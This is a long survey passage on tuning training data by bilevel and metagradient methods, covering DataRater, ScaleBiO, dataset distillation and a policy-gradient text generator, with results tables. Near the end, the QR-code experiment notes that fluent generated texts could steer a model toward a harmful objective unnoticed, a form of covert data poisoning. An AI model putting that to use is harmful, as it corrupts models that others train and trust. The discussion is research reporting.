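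In the one-parameter example with θ = 0.5, a validation target of 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the validation example moves θ to 0.53. This lowers the loss on B, whose target is 1, by 0.0146 and raises the loss on A, whose target is 0, by 0.0155. Stepping on B instead would lower the validation loss by 0.0138, and stepping on A would raise it by 0.0163. All four changes are close in size to the first-order estimate of 0.015. In the published version, Jain, Sasoglu and Montanari (2026) warn that the approximation may degrade if the validation step is too large or the loss is highly non-linear, so they use a tenth of the normal learning rate for that step.

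The full method trains a model on a random 4,096 examples from a pool of 36,864. After each pass, it fine-tunes the model on 1,024 validation examples and scores each remaining example in the pool by how much its loss changed. This requires no gradients for individual training examples. The method scores each example separately instead of dividing a fixed total weight among them, so the weights don't collapse. The final training set is the highest-scoring examples, either alone or with an equal number of random ones.

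Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in five set-ups, each with a different combination of target and pool. With 8,192 selected examples, half of them chosen at random, the method gave lower test loss than random selection, and in four of the five set-ups it also beat LESS, an established method that compares gradients. In some cases the gain was at least as large as that from doubling the number of selected examples. The method gave a small gain even when the whole pool came from the target distribution. In six set-ups for finding people's names in text, it again improved on random selection, while LESS did not.

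Including the random half worked better than taking only the top-scoring examples in three of the five Llama set-ups, and worse in the other two. The scores estimate how much an example would help if added to a random set, so they become less reliable as the selected set becomes less random.

One of the three scoring rules uses the absolute change in loss, so it also favours examples whose loss rises after training on the validation set. In the one-parameter example, it would rate A slightly above B, although training on A moves the model in the wrong direction. The rule still did well in the experiments, perhaps because in language data, examples with a large change in either direction are mostly related to the target.

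The comparison does not include a model trained on the 1,024 validation examples themselves, either alone or together with the selected examples. The validation examples come from the target, and there are as many of them as in the smallest selected set, so this would have been a hard baseline to beat.

### Doing without a separate validation set

Dukler, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *DIVA*, avoid setting data aside by using leave-one-out validation. They predict each training example with a model trained on all the others, and tune the weights to reduce the total loss of these predictions. Normally this would require training n models. They freeze a pretrained network and fit only a linear layer on its features, with squared loss and an L2 penalty, so a formula gives every leave-one-out prediction from a single fit:

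(fᵢ − hᵢyᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the ordinary prediction for example i, yᵢ is its label, and hᵢ is how strongly yᵢ influences fᵢ, which depends on the example's weight. For example, an equally weighted average of the labels 1, 2 and 6 predicts 3, and each label has an influence of one third. Leaving out the 6 gives (3 − 6/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5, which is the average of 1 and 2.

The leave-one-out loss counts every example equally, whatever its training weight, so the search cannot remove difficult examples from the loss by giving them zero weight. But the loss is an unbiased estimate of test loss only before the first update. After that, the weights on the other examples reflect how well they predicted example i, so example i is no longer truly held out. Dukler and colleagues therefore take only one to three gradient steps, in line with Bao's warning about large T.

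On six image data sets with many similar classes, such as aircraft models and bird species, this lowered test error by 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points, for example from 57.6% to 54.6% on aircraft. Weights tended to rise for clear pictures of a single plane and fall for pictures with several planes or odd poses. Dukler and colleagues also ran Ren and colleagues' method with a fifth of the training data held out, and it did 24 to 34 points worse than equal weights. A gap that large suggests the method was badly matched to these small data sets, so the result is weak evidence of how much holding out data harms performance.

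When 20% of the images were given random labels, the sign of the first gradient identified the mislabelled ones fairly well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) from 0.68 to 0.92. But the leave-one-out loss still includes the wrong labels, which a small clean validation set would exclude. The method also can't tune for a target that differs from the training data, since the training data are the target.

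### When the test data differ from the validation data too

So far, the test examples have come from the same distribution as the validation examples, which Bao and colleagues' bounds also assume. If the distributions differ, even successful tuning can increase the test loss. In the one-parameter example, tuning against a validation target of 0.8 moves θ from 0.5 to 0.8. If the test target is 1, the test loss drops from 0.125 to 0.02. If it is 0.2, the test loss rises from 0.045 to 0.18. If it is 1.5, tuning helps, but no weighting can get θ above 1, because no training example has a higher target.

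Jain and colleagues try to prepare for an unknown test distribution by using hard examples for validation. In the simpler version, they train an ordinary classifier and rank the examples by margin, the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong one. The tenth of the examples with the lowest margins becomes the validation set, and the rest are used to train a new classifier and a scoring network. In the other version, a third network learns the split while the classifier trains, looking for validation examples that the reweighted classifier gets wrong. This takes about 1.6 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 2.4 times for training twice.

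With unlimited data and unrestricted models, the learned split provably yields a classifier that minimises loss on the subset that is hardest to fit. This guarantee is weaker than protection against every subset, because the split is chosen first and the classifier then adapts to it. There is also little reason to reweight under these assumptions, so any practical benefit must come from finite data or limited models, which the theorem doesn't cover.

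The experiments are more informative. Three of the test sets come from places missing from both the training and validation data. Camelyon has breast-cancer tissue images from different sources. iWildCam has wildlife photographs from 441 camera locations for training and 111 others for testing. The retinopathy models were trained on eye scans from US hospitals, and the shifted test scans come from another country. The table gives accuracy for each choice of validation examples.

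| Test set | Equal weights | Easy | Random | Hard | Learned split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon, new sources | 70.22% | 70.13% | 70.22% | 71.06% | 71.43% |
| iWildCam, new locations | 71.32% | 72.12% | 71.46% | 72.56% | 72.68% |
| Retinopathy, new country | 86.1% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| Retinopathy, same source as training | 90.65% | 89.86% | 91.00% | 91.78% | 91.89% |

Tuning the weights on hard validation examples improved on equal weights by 0.8 to 1.2 points in all three shifted tests, while tuning on random ones made almost no difference. On the wildlife photographs, even easy examples did better than random ones. The table gives no spread over repeated runs, so differences of this size could partly be noise. Zhou and colleagues' MAPLE, which made large gains when the training data came in parts with different misleading clues, improved on equal weights by at most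 0.3 points here.

In the two retinopathy rows, hard validation examples added 1.1 points on scans like the training data and 0.8 on scans from the new country. The drop between the two test sets was 4.6 points with equal weights and 4.9 with hard validation examples. This suggests the classifier got better in general, and part of that improvement carried over to the new country, but it did not become more robust to the change of country.

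A gain on these test sets shows that hard images from the old hospitals or camera locations have something in common with images from the new ones. It is weak evidence about other kinds of change, such as a scanner that produces an artefact missing from every training image. The gain also depends on hard examples being correctly labelled. Jain and colleagues note that their margin-based selection is not competitive when label noise is very high, probably because many of the hardest examples are then mislabelled.

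In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the validation images came from the same places as the training images, so the tuning did not favour weightings that carry over to new places. A more direct approach would follow *OoD-Bench* and validate on places missing from the training set.

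## What has reweighting gained in training large models?

Companies that train large models usually have far more raw data than they have the compute to train on. A run that skips one document can use another instead, so dropping data doesn't shrink the training set. Large-model training is therefore closer to the exam example, where the student could spend the hours on any topic, than to reweighting a fixed sample. The gains are harder to interpret, though, because raw web data contain a lot of junk. A tuned filter may lower test error just by removing that junk, without any useful mismatch among the good data.

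### DataRater

Calian and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the same-distribution setting on text by tuning a scoring network against held-out text from the same collection that the network will filter. The method succeeds if a model trained on the filtered text predicts the unfiltered text, including its junk, better than a model trained on the unfiltered text.

They did this separately for three collections. The Pile combines many sources, from court opinions to web pages, and has had the least cleaning. C4 consists of English web pages that its makers cleaned with hand-written rules, which detect the language and remove repeated passages and lines without closing punctuation. Raw C4 is a version of C4 with much less cleaning.

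The scorer is a transformer with 50 million parameters that reads a whole passage and outputs one number. Calian and colleagues tuned it with the set-up described earlier, in which eight language models train side by side and the hypergradient covers two training steps. Each training step used 128 passages, and each validation loss used another 128. To steady the tuning, they passed each model's hypergradient through its own optimiser and updated the scorer by the average of the results. They used the scorer from after 8,000 updates.

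The last step is filtering, which uses only the ranking of the scores. To fill a batch of 128 passages while discarding 75%, the scorer processes 512 and keeps the top 128. Calian and colleagues chose the discard rate by trying 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% with a 50-million-parameter model. The best rates were 75% for the Pile, 50% for raw C4 and 10% for cleaned C4. These rates were also best for models with 150 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters, so searching with the small model was enough.

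The table shows the results for the largest model, without and with filtering. The last five rows are multiple-choice tests of common sense and basic science.

| Measure | The Pile | Raw C4 | Cleaned C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text from the same collection | 2.08 → 2.03 | 1.64 → 1.59 | 2.64 → 2.63 |
| Loss on Wikipedia | 2.35 → 2.24 | 3.01 → 2.99 | 2.95 → 2.97 |
| HellaSwag | 41.47 → 46.15% | 34.97 → 36.90% | 50.32 → 50.81% |
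| PIQA | 68.12 → 69.70% | 64.96 → 66.65% | 72.47 → 72.63% |
| SIQA | 44.68 → 44.47% | 43.65 → 43.86% | 44.17 → 45.65% |
| ARC Easy | 43.16 → 44.91% | 38.25 → 35.96% | 42.11 → 43.16% |
| CommonsenseQA | 30.71 → 33.09% | 27.60 → 28.42% | 31.20 → 32.02% |

Across all four model sizes, filtering helped in 73 of 84 comparisons, and most of the exceptions were on cleaned C4. The five multiple-choice tests lie outside the validation distribution, and at the largest size four of them improved on both the Pile and raw C4, so some of the gain carried over to other tasks. Wikipedia is a weaker check of this for the Pile, because it is one of the Pile's sources.

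Filtering also sped up training. In the best case, a 1-billion-parameter model matched the unfiltered baseline's final performance with 46.6% less compute, including the compute used to run the scorer. Tuning the scorer takes more compute than this saves (58% of one such run), so even in the best case filtering reduces total compute only from the second model of that size. A model that needs ten times the compute would make up for the tuning on its first run if it saved the same fraction, but the experiments stop at 1 billion parameters.

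The gain in validation loss shrank with scale. On the Pile it fell from 0.23 for the smallest model to 0.05 for the largest, and raw C4 showed the same pattern. The largest model also trained on about 25 billion tokens, compared with 1.3 billion for the smallest, which fits the theory that a better mix helps less as the training budget grows. The gain in HellaSwag accuracy on the Pile instead rose with scale, from 0.5 points to 4.7, partly because the smallest model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

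### Was DataRater removing junk or finding a better mix?

The lowest-scoring passages on the Pile include text with broken encoding, scanning errors, tables of numbers, private encryption keys and long stretches of blank space. The held-out text contains the same kinds of junk, so discarding it from the training set creates a mismatch with the target, but a rather uninteresting one. No amount of training will teach a model to predict a random key, so training on keys wastes compute.

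The scorer also gives low scores to non-English text, which makes up less than 3% of the Pile, even though that text isn't junk. The allocation rule would normally give a rare component more than its share, but when the budget is small it can be best to leave out the rarest components altogether, as in Novikov's example with four items. That may have happened here, and it would be a problem if the model needed to read other languages.

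Reweighting gained very little on cleaned C4, which gives the best indication of what correcting a mismatch achieves when most of the data is already good. The best discard rate was the lowest that Calian and colleagues tried, and the validation loss fell by 0.01. However, C4 is all web pages, and changing the mix should help more in a collection with more varied sources, such as the Pile. Filtering did change the proportions of the Pile's sources, but the experiment did not separate the effect of that change from the effect of removing junk.

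The only baseline was unfiltered text, which is the right comparison for testing whether natural proportions are best, but not for choosing between the scorer and ordinary cleaning rules. The table allows a rough comparison with such rules, because hand-written ones turned raw C4 into cleaned C4. A model trained on cleaned C4 without DataRater scored 50.3% on HellaSwag, against 36.9% for a model trained on raw C4 with DataRater. The model trained on cleaned C4 also did better on the other four tests and on Wikipedia.

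This isn't quite fair to DataRater, because its scorer was trained to lower the loss on raw web pages, and it did. Someone who wants a model that answers questions should tune against data closer to questions. When Calian and colleagues used conversations written or chosen by people as the validation data in a side experiment, the scorer strongly favoured forums, Quora and podcasts. *SkillRater* (2026) extends DataRater to models that handle both images and text. It trains separate scorers for visual understanding, reading text in images, and science and mathematics, on the grounds that a single scorer improves some abilities at the expense of others.

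### Choosing image–caption pairs by metagradient descent

Engstrom and colleagues worked in the known-target setting. They entered the small track of DataComp, a contest in which entrants choose training data from the same 12.8 million image–caption pairs from the web. Everyone trains the same version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, for the same number of steps. The score is the average over 38 tests, from recognising traffic signs to finding tumours in tissue images.

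Their whole-number counts of how often each pair appears behave differently from continuous weights because each update uses only the sign of the derivative. A pair gains one copy whether it would help slightly or a lot. The pairs also don't compete for a fixed total. After ten updates no pair can have gained more than ten copies, so the weight cannot collapse onto a few examples as normalised weights can.

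A pair whose count has dropped to zero can return, because the method computes derivatives for absent pairs too. But counts can't go below zero, so the data set tends to grow. To stop this, Engstrom and colleagues eventually fixed its size and, at each update, added the pairs with the most helpful derivatives and removed those with the least helpful. They updated one eighth of the pool at a time. They also had to put copies of the same pair in different batches, because CLIP learns by telling the pairs in a batch apart and can't do this with identical pairs.

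The tuned selection beat the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had beaten training on the unfiltered pool. The baselines were reasonable, since they also included the best of the simple filters proposed by the contest's organisers. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) describes a filter of this kind, which keeps the 30% of image-caption pairs that match best according to an existing CLIP model.

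That filter uses no examples from the 38 tests, whereas Engstrom and colleagues tuned against about 2.8 million images from the training sets that accompany most of them. Some of the gain therefore comes from having detailed information about the tests. The team had no tuning images for 11 of them, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The contest score averages all 38, so it doesn't show how much the selection helped on those 11.

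Exact comparisons between DataComp results are also risky, because the contest distributes links rather than images and many links have died. Engstrom and colleagues could recover about 80% of the pool, and *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* reports recovering only 8.77 million pairs, or 69%.

The gain here is a better final score for a fixed amount of training, with no claim about speed. When the raw data differ from the target, tuning mostly moves the weighted training distribution towards the target, as importance weights would, and removes pairs whose captions don't describe their images. The gain is therefore not evidence that a mismatch between the training and target distributions helps.

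### Choosing instruction data

Engstrom and colleagues used the same method to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a small open language model from Google, on instructions paired with answers. The training pool combined four public data sets. The targets were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and BBH, a set of reasoning problems.

| Training data | BBH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 35.2% | 41.2% |
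| Examples chosen by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Tuned counts | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The comparison with these baselines was fair, since Engstrom and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each. The gains are small. The BBH test has 920 questions, so 1.5 points is about 14 questions, roughly one standard error for a single score. The MMLU gain is more reliable because that test has 18,721 questions. The gap between the loss on the few dozen target examples and the loss on separate validation examples also widened during tuning. Adding the target examples to the training data would have been a useful extra baseline.

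In the October 2026 instruction-tuning experiment from *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, tuning one weight per example did less well than ranking examples by their relevance to the target. Averaged over the mathematics and programming tests, random selection scored 21.5%, ScaleBiO with a weight for every example scored 21.7%, and SEAL, a variant of ScaleBiO that needs less computation, scored 20.7%. Two methods that rank by relevance, LESS and RDS+, scored 23.9% and 24.5%.

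ScaleBiO was at a disadvantage in this test because it could choose only from the 50,000 examples whose weights it had tuned, while LESS and RDS+ could choose from all 197,000. It beat random selection by 2 points in mathematics but trailed it by 1.6 in programming. Du, Yang and Li found a similar ranking when the aim was to find harmful training examples. Fine-tuning on the examples selected by ScaleBiO's weights led to unsafe replies to 37.4% of harmful requests, compared with 29.3% for random examples and 42.6% for those chosen by a simple rule based on distance from the validation examples.

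### Weights for whole sources

ScaleBiO did better in its original form, with one weight per data source. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned language models for mathematics on 20,000 examples drawn from ten sources containing 2.4 million in total. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. RHO-LOSS, one of the two rival methods, favours examples on which the model's loss is still well above that of a reference model.

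| Model | Equal weight on every source | Better of LESS and RHO-LOSS | ScaleBiO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.6% | 53.8% | 56.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.3% | 57.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 65.0% | 71.6% | 74.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 78.1% | Ran out of memory | 87.1% |

On MATH, a harder set of problems, the gains over equal weights ranged from 0.9 to 5.8 points. Another experiment tested how well models followed general instructions, using a pool of 4.2 million examples from 18 sources. ScaleBiO again came first for all three models that Pan and colleagues tested. On a test of only 80 questions, an AI judge gave it scores of 7.1 to 7.8 out of 10, against 5.3 to 6.7 for equal weights.

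Equal weights are a weak baseline here, because Pan and colleagues deliberately included sources with little connection to the test, such as conversations in many languages. The gain over the better competing method, 1.5 to 2.5 points on GSM8K, is a fairer measure. The experiments do not include the sources' natural proportions or a hand-chosen mix, which a developer would probably try first.

The learned weights were specific to a family of models. Weights tuned on Llama-3-8B raised the score of Llama-3-70B on general instructions from 7.85 to 8.05, but Llama, Qwen and Gemma models got quite different weights for the same sources. Pan and colleagues suspect that this reflects what each family had already learned in pre-training, since a mathematics source, for example, helps a model less if it has already been trained on plenty of mathematics.

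### Tuning the mix for pre-training

Pan and colleagues also ran a small test of whether the best mix matches the target. The training data were half English and half Chinese, the validation data were 60% Chinese, and ScaleBiO's weights settled close to 60% for Chinese. They treated 60% as the correct answer. Under the allocation rule, the best share with a limited budget for new examples would be lower, at 55% if error falls as 1/n and closer to 60% if it falls more slowly. The test is too coarse to distinguish these shares, and it doesn't support deliberately choosing a mix that differs from the target.

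The ScaleBiO paper did not test the method in pre-training because of the compute it would need. Most of the direct evidence on pre-training mixes comes from experiments already described. In those, mismatch gave a large gain on Medvedev and colleagues' invented skills but no clear lasting gain on Wang, Zhang and colleagues' real text.

DataRater also reports that training on a collection with altered proportions lowered the loss on the original collection. Calian and colleagues tried weights per source, per token and per passage, and filtering whole passages worked best, which suggests that the proportions of sources are not the best thing to tune. This may be because most of the Pile's sources contain some passages with very low scores, and a single weight for a source can't remove them without also reducing the good ones.

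### Weights that change during training

A model may need different data early and late in training, in which case tuning the weights alongside the model would have an advantage over choosing data in advance. Grangier, Ablin and Hannun (2023), in *Adaptive Training Distributions with Scalable Online Bilevel Optimization*, tested this in the known-target setting before the larger studies. They trained on a large general data set with a small scoring network that updated throughout, then fine-tuned the model on about 2,000 to 10,000 examples from the target, depending on the task.

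The baseline skipped the scoring network but fine-tuned on the target examples, so it controls for the possibility that validation examples are more useful as training data. The table gives results on three tasks: predicting Reuters news stories, translating news from English into German, and sorting photographs into 67 classes. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one, and higher is better.

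| Method, each followed by fine-tuning | Reuters (loss) | Translation (BLEU) | Photographs (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data selection | 0.864 | 34.1 | 54.9% |
| Classifier that tells target from general data | 0.892 | 38.0 | 57.5% |
| Best of three bilevel methods | 0.819 | 37.3 | 53.9% |

The bilevel methods did best on news text, worse than a simple classifier on translation, and slightly worse than no selection on photographs. The method of Ren and colleagues, which computes new weights for every batch and keeps no information between batches, did worse than no selection on all three. Keeping a scoring network from one batch to the next seems to matter.

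Grangier and colleagues found a check that takes little compute and predicted these differences. They measured how often a target example's gradient was closer in direction to the gradient of a target batch than to that of a general batch. This happened 86% of the time for news text, 78% for translation and 50% for photographs. Since 50% is no better than chance, the gradients for photographs contained no usable signal about which data to prefer. Anyone considering a bilevel method can run this check before starting the tuning.

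They also found that changing the weights during training had no benefit in itself. A new model trained from the start with the scorer's final weights did as well as the model trained alongside the scorer, with losses of 1.044 and 1.047. The scorer concentrated its weight on few examples, so drawing batches in exact proportion to the weights, with repeats allowed, almost doubled the loss. Forbidding repeats within a batch solved this by making each batch more varied.

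Yu, Han and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization*, finding that it helped to keep changing the weights during training. They split the pre-training of a 370-million-parameter language model into five stages, with equal weights in the first. At the start of each later stage they froze the language model and updated a weighting model with a one-step hypergradient. The weighting model takes eight passages at a time, so a passage's weight can depend on the other seven. Language models trained with the weighting model from a single stage, early or late, performed worse than the one whose passage weights kept changing.

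The later weighting models gave more weight to passages that require expert knowledge and less to good writing. Using the last one from the start of training helped at first but later limited the model's improvement, which Yu and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the data. Grangier and colleagues' model had fewer than 10 million parameters and a single narrow target, so it may have had less need for the weighting to change during training.

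The overall gains were modest. After 30 billion tokens, the average over nine tests was 45.0% with the weighting model and 44.0% without. Most of that difference came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, which rose by 7.2 points while the other eight tests rose by 0.2 on average. BoolQ is also noisy at this scale, and its score fluctuated by about 5 points between stages even without weighting. When the prompts included two worked examples, the average gain was 1.3 points, and BoolQ again contributed the most.

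Yu and colleagues validated on LAMBADA, which tests guessing a passage's last word from its wider context. The nine final tests differ from both LAMBADA and the training text, so their study comes closer to the unseen-target setting than the others. Two-example accuracy was 45.1% with equal weights, 46.4% with weights tuned on LAMBADA, and 46.1% with weights tuned on held-out training text. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on using a validation set unlike the training data.

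They compared the method with two stronger baselines on a model of 1.3 billion parameters, reusing the weighting model from the smaller model. Training on random text gave 47.6%, and adding the weights raised this to 48.7%. QuRating, which selects text with a quality rater trained on a language model's judgements, gave 50.3% without bilevel tuning and 51.0% with the weights added. Training on twice as much random text gave 51.4%.

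Doubling the text doubles the compute, while running the weighting model adds about 9%. If each doubling adds 3.8 points, 9% more training would add about half a point, so the weights gave roughly twice the gain expected from training on extra text with the same compute. This comparison excludes the compute used to tune the weighting model.

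## Can synthetic training examples be tuned in the same way?

We can use gradients to tune the content of a training example as well as its weight. Tuning the content can produce models that no weighting can, because weighting only changes the mixture of the existing examples' gradients in each update, but a new example can add a gradient in a direction that none of them has.

### What an addition can do that a weight cannot

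Suppose a model has two parameters, θ, and the loss on each example is half the squared distance between θ and that example's target. Training example A has target (1, 0), training example B has target (0, 1), and the validation target is (1, 1). Training ends at the weighted average of the two training targets, which lies on the line between them. The point on that line closest to (1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), so equal weights are best and give a validation loss of 0.25. From there, a step on A moves θ in the direction (0.5, −0.5), and a step on B moves it in the direction (−0.5, 0.5). Each step raises one parameter by as much as it lowers the other, so no mixture of them raises both.

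Suppose we add a third example with its target at (2, 2) and give all three the same weight. The average becomes (1, 1) and the validation loss drops to zero. Gradient descent can find this example. If the new target s moves, θ̂ moves a third as far, so the gradient of the validation loss with respect to s is (θ̂ − (1, 1))/3. If s starts at (0.5, 0.5), this gradient is (−1/6, −1/6), and gradient descent moves s up the diagonal to (2, 2).

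Adding a copy of the validation example instead would bring θ̂ only to (2/3, 2/3), with a validation loss of 0.11. The tuned example overshoots the validation target because it must offset A and B, so it is specific to them. A model trained on the tuned example alone ends at (2, 2), where the validation loss is 1, four times the loss from training on A and B alone.

### Changing images by gradient descent

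An image is a grid of numbers, so the chain rule can run back through training to its pixels, as it does to the example weights. In 2018, Tongzhou Wang and colleagues introduced dataset distillation, which aims to replace a large training set with a few synthetic images. According to Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, the original method backpropagated the final model's performance through many training steps. Later methods used goals that took less computation, such as making the synthetic images produce the same gradients as real ones.

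Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues proposed generative teaching networks in 2019 to speed up architecture search, in which researchers compare many network designs. The method tunes a network that generates the training data, instead of tuning the data directly. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, with a synthetic environment that trains an agent faster than the real one.

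Cazenavette and colleagues freeze a large pretrained vision model and train only a linear classifier on its features. At each step they draw a random classifier, compute its gradients on real and synthetic images, and change the synthetic pixels to bring the two gradients closer in direction. The method matches single gradients and does not differentiate a validation loss through training. The table shows test accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes when the classifier trains on one image per class, with a column for each pretrained model.

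| Training images | CLIP | DINO-v2 | EVA-02 | MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled with the same model | 63.0% | 75.0% | 70.3% | 63.2% |
| Distilled with DINO-v2 | 54.1% | 75.0% | 65.4% | 60.0% |
| Distilled with CLIP | 63.0% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 39.5% |
| Real image nearest the class average | 53.9% | 69.5% | 58.1% | 57.4% |
| Random real image | 31.7% | 50.3% | 37.7% | 38.8% |
| All 1.3 million real images | 78.7% | 83.0% | 81.7% | 76.5% |

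The distilled images beat any real image but not the full data set, so they make the training set smaller without raising the best achievable accuracy. They also tend to lie at the edge of their class's cluster of features or outside it, much as the tuned example at (2, 2) overshot its target. Cazenavette and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the images contain exaggerated features that distinguish the classes. In Canatar and colleagues' digit experiment, by contrast, the best real images were typical of their class.

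Distilled images transferred unevenly between models. Those made with DINO-v2 did at least as well on every model as real images chosen for that model, but those made with CLIP did hardly better on MoCo-v3 than random photographs. Plain pixel optimisation produced patterns that suited only the model used for distillation, so Cazenavette and colleagues built each image from layers at several resolutions, and randomly flipped it, cropped it and added noise to it during tuning.

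Other work on distillation reports the same weakness. *DIVER* (2026) attributes it to optimising pixels against one simple network, when users usually want to train more complex ones on the images. In *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (2025), cutting the distilled ImageNet set from 50 images per class to 10 lowered the accuracy of two vision transformers by more than 40%, while convolutional networks lost much less.

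### Rewarding a text generator

Gradients can't adjust text directly, because one word can't be moved slightly towards another. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by training a generator to write text that earns a high reward. *Learning To Simulate* (2018) used a similar method, in which a policy chose the settings of a data simulator, a model trained on the resulting data, and the model's validation accuracy was the reward. But this gives only one reward per data set and training run. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, estimate that such an approach could take thousands of times as much compute as ordinary reinforcement learning for language models.

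Their alternative, the Dataset Policy Gradient, gives each text its own reward:

1. The generator writes a batch of texts. In the experiments it is Llama 3.2 Instruct, with a prompt to rephrase Wikipedia articles.
2. A copy of the target model trains on the batch, with a sample weight of 1 on every text.
3. A measure Φ scores the trained copy. Φ can be anything differentiable, such as the negative of the loss on a benchmark.
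4. The method of Engstrom and colleagues gives the derivative of Φ with respect to each text's weight, and this derivative is the text's reward.
5. A standard algorithm called GRPO compares texts written from the same article and makes the generator more likely to write the ones with higher rewards. The next batch starts again from the original target model.

The sample weights stay at 1 and are used only to measure each text's effect. In the two-parameter example, suppose θ is at (0.5, 0.5) and the generator proposes examples with targets at (2, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 0). After one small step of plain gradient descent, their rewards are proportional to 1.5, 0 and −0.5. The generator's update therefore favours examples like the first, although the original training set contained no such examples.

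### Why the reward is a derivative at weight 1

If a generator becomes slightly more likely to write a text x, this has nearly the same effect as slightly raising the weight on x. Let p be the current generator and π a slightly changed one. The importance weight π(x)/p(x) makes texts from p stand in for texts from π. It equals 1 when the generators are the same, and there its derivative with respect to the generator's parameters is the derivative of log π(x). By the chain rule, the gradient of Φ with respect to those parameters is

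Σᵢ (∂Φ/∂wᵢ) ∇ log π(xᵢ)

This is the usual formula for reinforcement learning, with ∂Φ/∂wᵢ as the reward for text i.

The formula is only approximate because a changed generator would write different texts, whereas the weights re-emphasise the same ones. The average training gradient is identical in both cases but the noise differs, as it did when An and colleagues compared weighting with resampling. Thrush and colleagues prove that the difference between this gradient and the ideal one is at most of order

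η^(1/4) B^(−1/2) + √(ηT)

where η is the target model's learning rate, B its batch size and T its number of training steps. Quadrupling the batch size halves the first term but does nothing for the second, which is small only when the learning rate is small compared with 1/T.

The theorem assumes that the target model trains by plain stochastic gradient descent on a smooth, convex loss, and that the generator uses the plain policy gradient. It also requires Φ to be bounded and to vary smoothly with the generator. The theorem doesn't cover the successful experiments, because neural-network losses aren't convex and those experiments used Adam and GRPO. Thrush and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for Adam.

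### Writing a QR code into a model's weights

Thrush and colleagues chose unusual targets to find out how precisely the method can steer a model. In one experiment, Φ rewarded changes to a 21 × 21 patch of the output weights of GPT-2, a small language model, when the signs of the changes matched the black and white squares of a QR code. For each of the 200 generator updates, they trained GPT-2 for 96 steps on 98,304 rephrased articles. Afterwards, 96 steps of ordinary training on the generator's texts left a scannable code in the weights. They ran this experiment only once.

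In a smaller version, with a 6 × 7 picture of the number 67, they computed the rewards through 1, 8 or 96 training steps. They kept the total number of generated texts the same and always tested with 96 steps. More steps tended to give better and steadier results, though the link was weak. Only Adam with 96 steps got every pixel right, in a second run after the first had come close. The generated texts still read like ordinary rephrased articles, so someone could use the same gradients for a harmful objective and a reader might notice nothing wrong with the training data.

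Another goal was to shrink the overall size (the ℓ² norm) of the same weight matrix. Again, only Adam gave reasonable progress, and rewards computed through a single step stopped helping early. The reduction was small, and the texts in one successful run turned into strings of unrelated words.

A further experiment used a larger target model and only one training step. Φ measured how well the target model predicted stories in German, Spanish, French or Italian. The prompts and articles were in English and did not mention translation, but the generator learned to write in the right language. The Spanish generator learned the story style before the language. Simpler rewards failed. For example, when a language classifier supplied the reward for Spanish, the generator ended up repeating a few Spanish words.

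The method failed on these targets when plain gradient descent replaced Adam, even after a search over up to 14 learning rates. With one plain step, the reward reduces to the dot product of the text's gradient and the target's gradient, as in the one-step method of Ren and colleagues. Adam rescales each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a text can have a large effect through parameters whose gradients are usually tiny. The dot product does not account for this.

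These targets show control over the trained model, not better generalisation. A QR code in the weights doesn't help a model predict new text.

### Lower loss on text held out from tuning

The language experiment does test generalisation. Thrush and colleagues split the stories, which come from the LAMBADA benchmark, into 2,320 for tuning, 515 for validation and 2,320 for testing. They trained models on 10 million tokens from each generator, far more training than the single step used in tuning, and measured perplexity on the test stories. Perplexity is an exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The generators had been tuned for the Instruct version of Llama 3.2, not the Base version.

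| Extra training data | German, Instruct | Spanish, Instruct | German, Base | Spanish, Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 | 204.3 | 93.1 | 163.0 |
| Untuned generator | 141.0 | 218.4 | 89.5 | 144.8 |
| Generator tuned with plain gradient descent | 98.7 | 53.6 | 61.3 | 33.6 |
| Generator tuned with Adam | 64.0 | 31.1 | 35.0 | 20.2 |
| The tuning stories themselves | 43.8 | 17.9 | 30.4 | 14.3 |

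The synthetic texts lowered the loss on unseen stories and transferred to a closely related model. Even the texts from the generator tuned with plain gradient descent helped, although they were in the wrong language. But training directly on the tuning stories worked better in every case, including French and Italian.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, compared generating new text with selecting existing text when data is scarce. They trained a 400-million-parameter language model on 0.8 billion tokens, a tenth of the recommended amount, and repeated the text until the model stopped improving. Its accuracy averaged 46.8% across nine tests, compared with 51.2% for a model trained on fresh text throughout. Selecting the most useful existing texts for further repetition raised the average to 47.1%, closing 9% of the gap. Their method,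 SynPro, which uses a generator to rewrite the same text in new forms, reached 50.3%, closing 79% of the gap.

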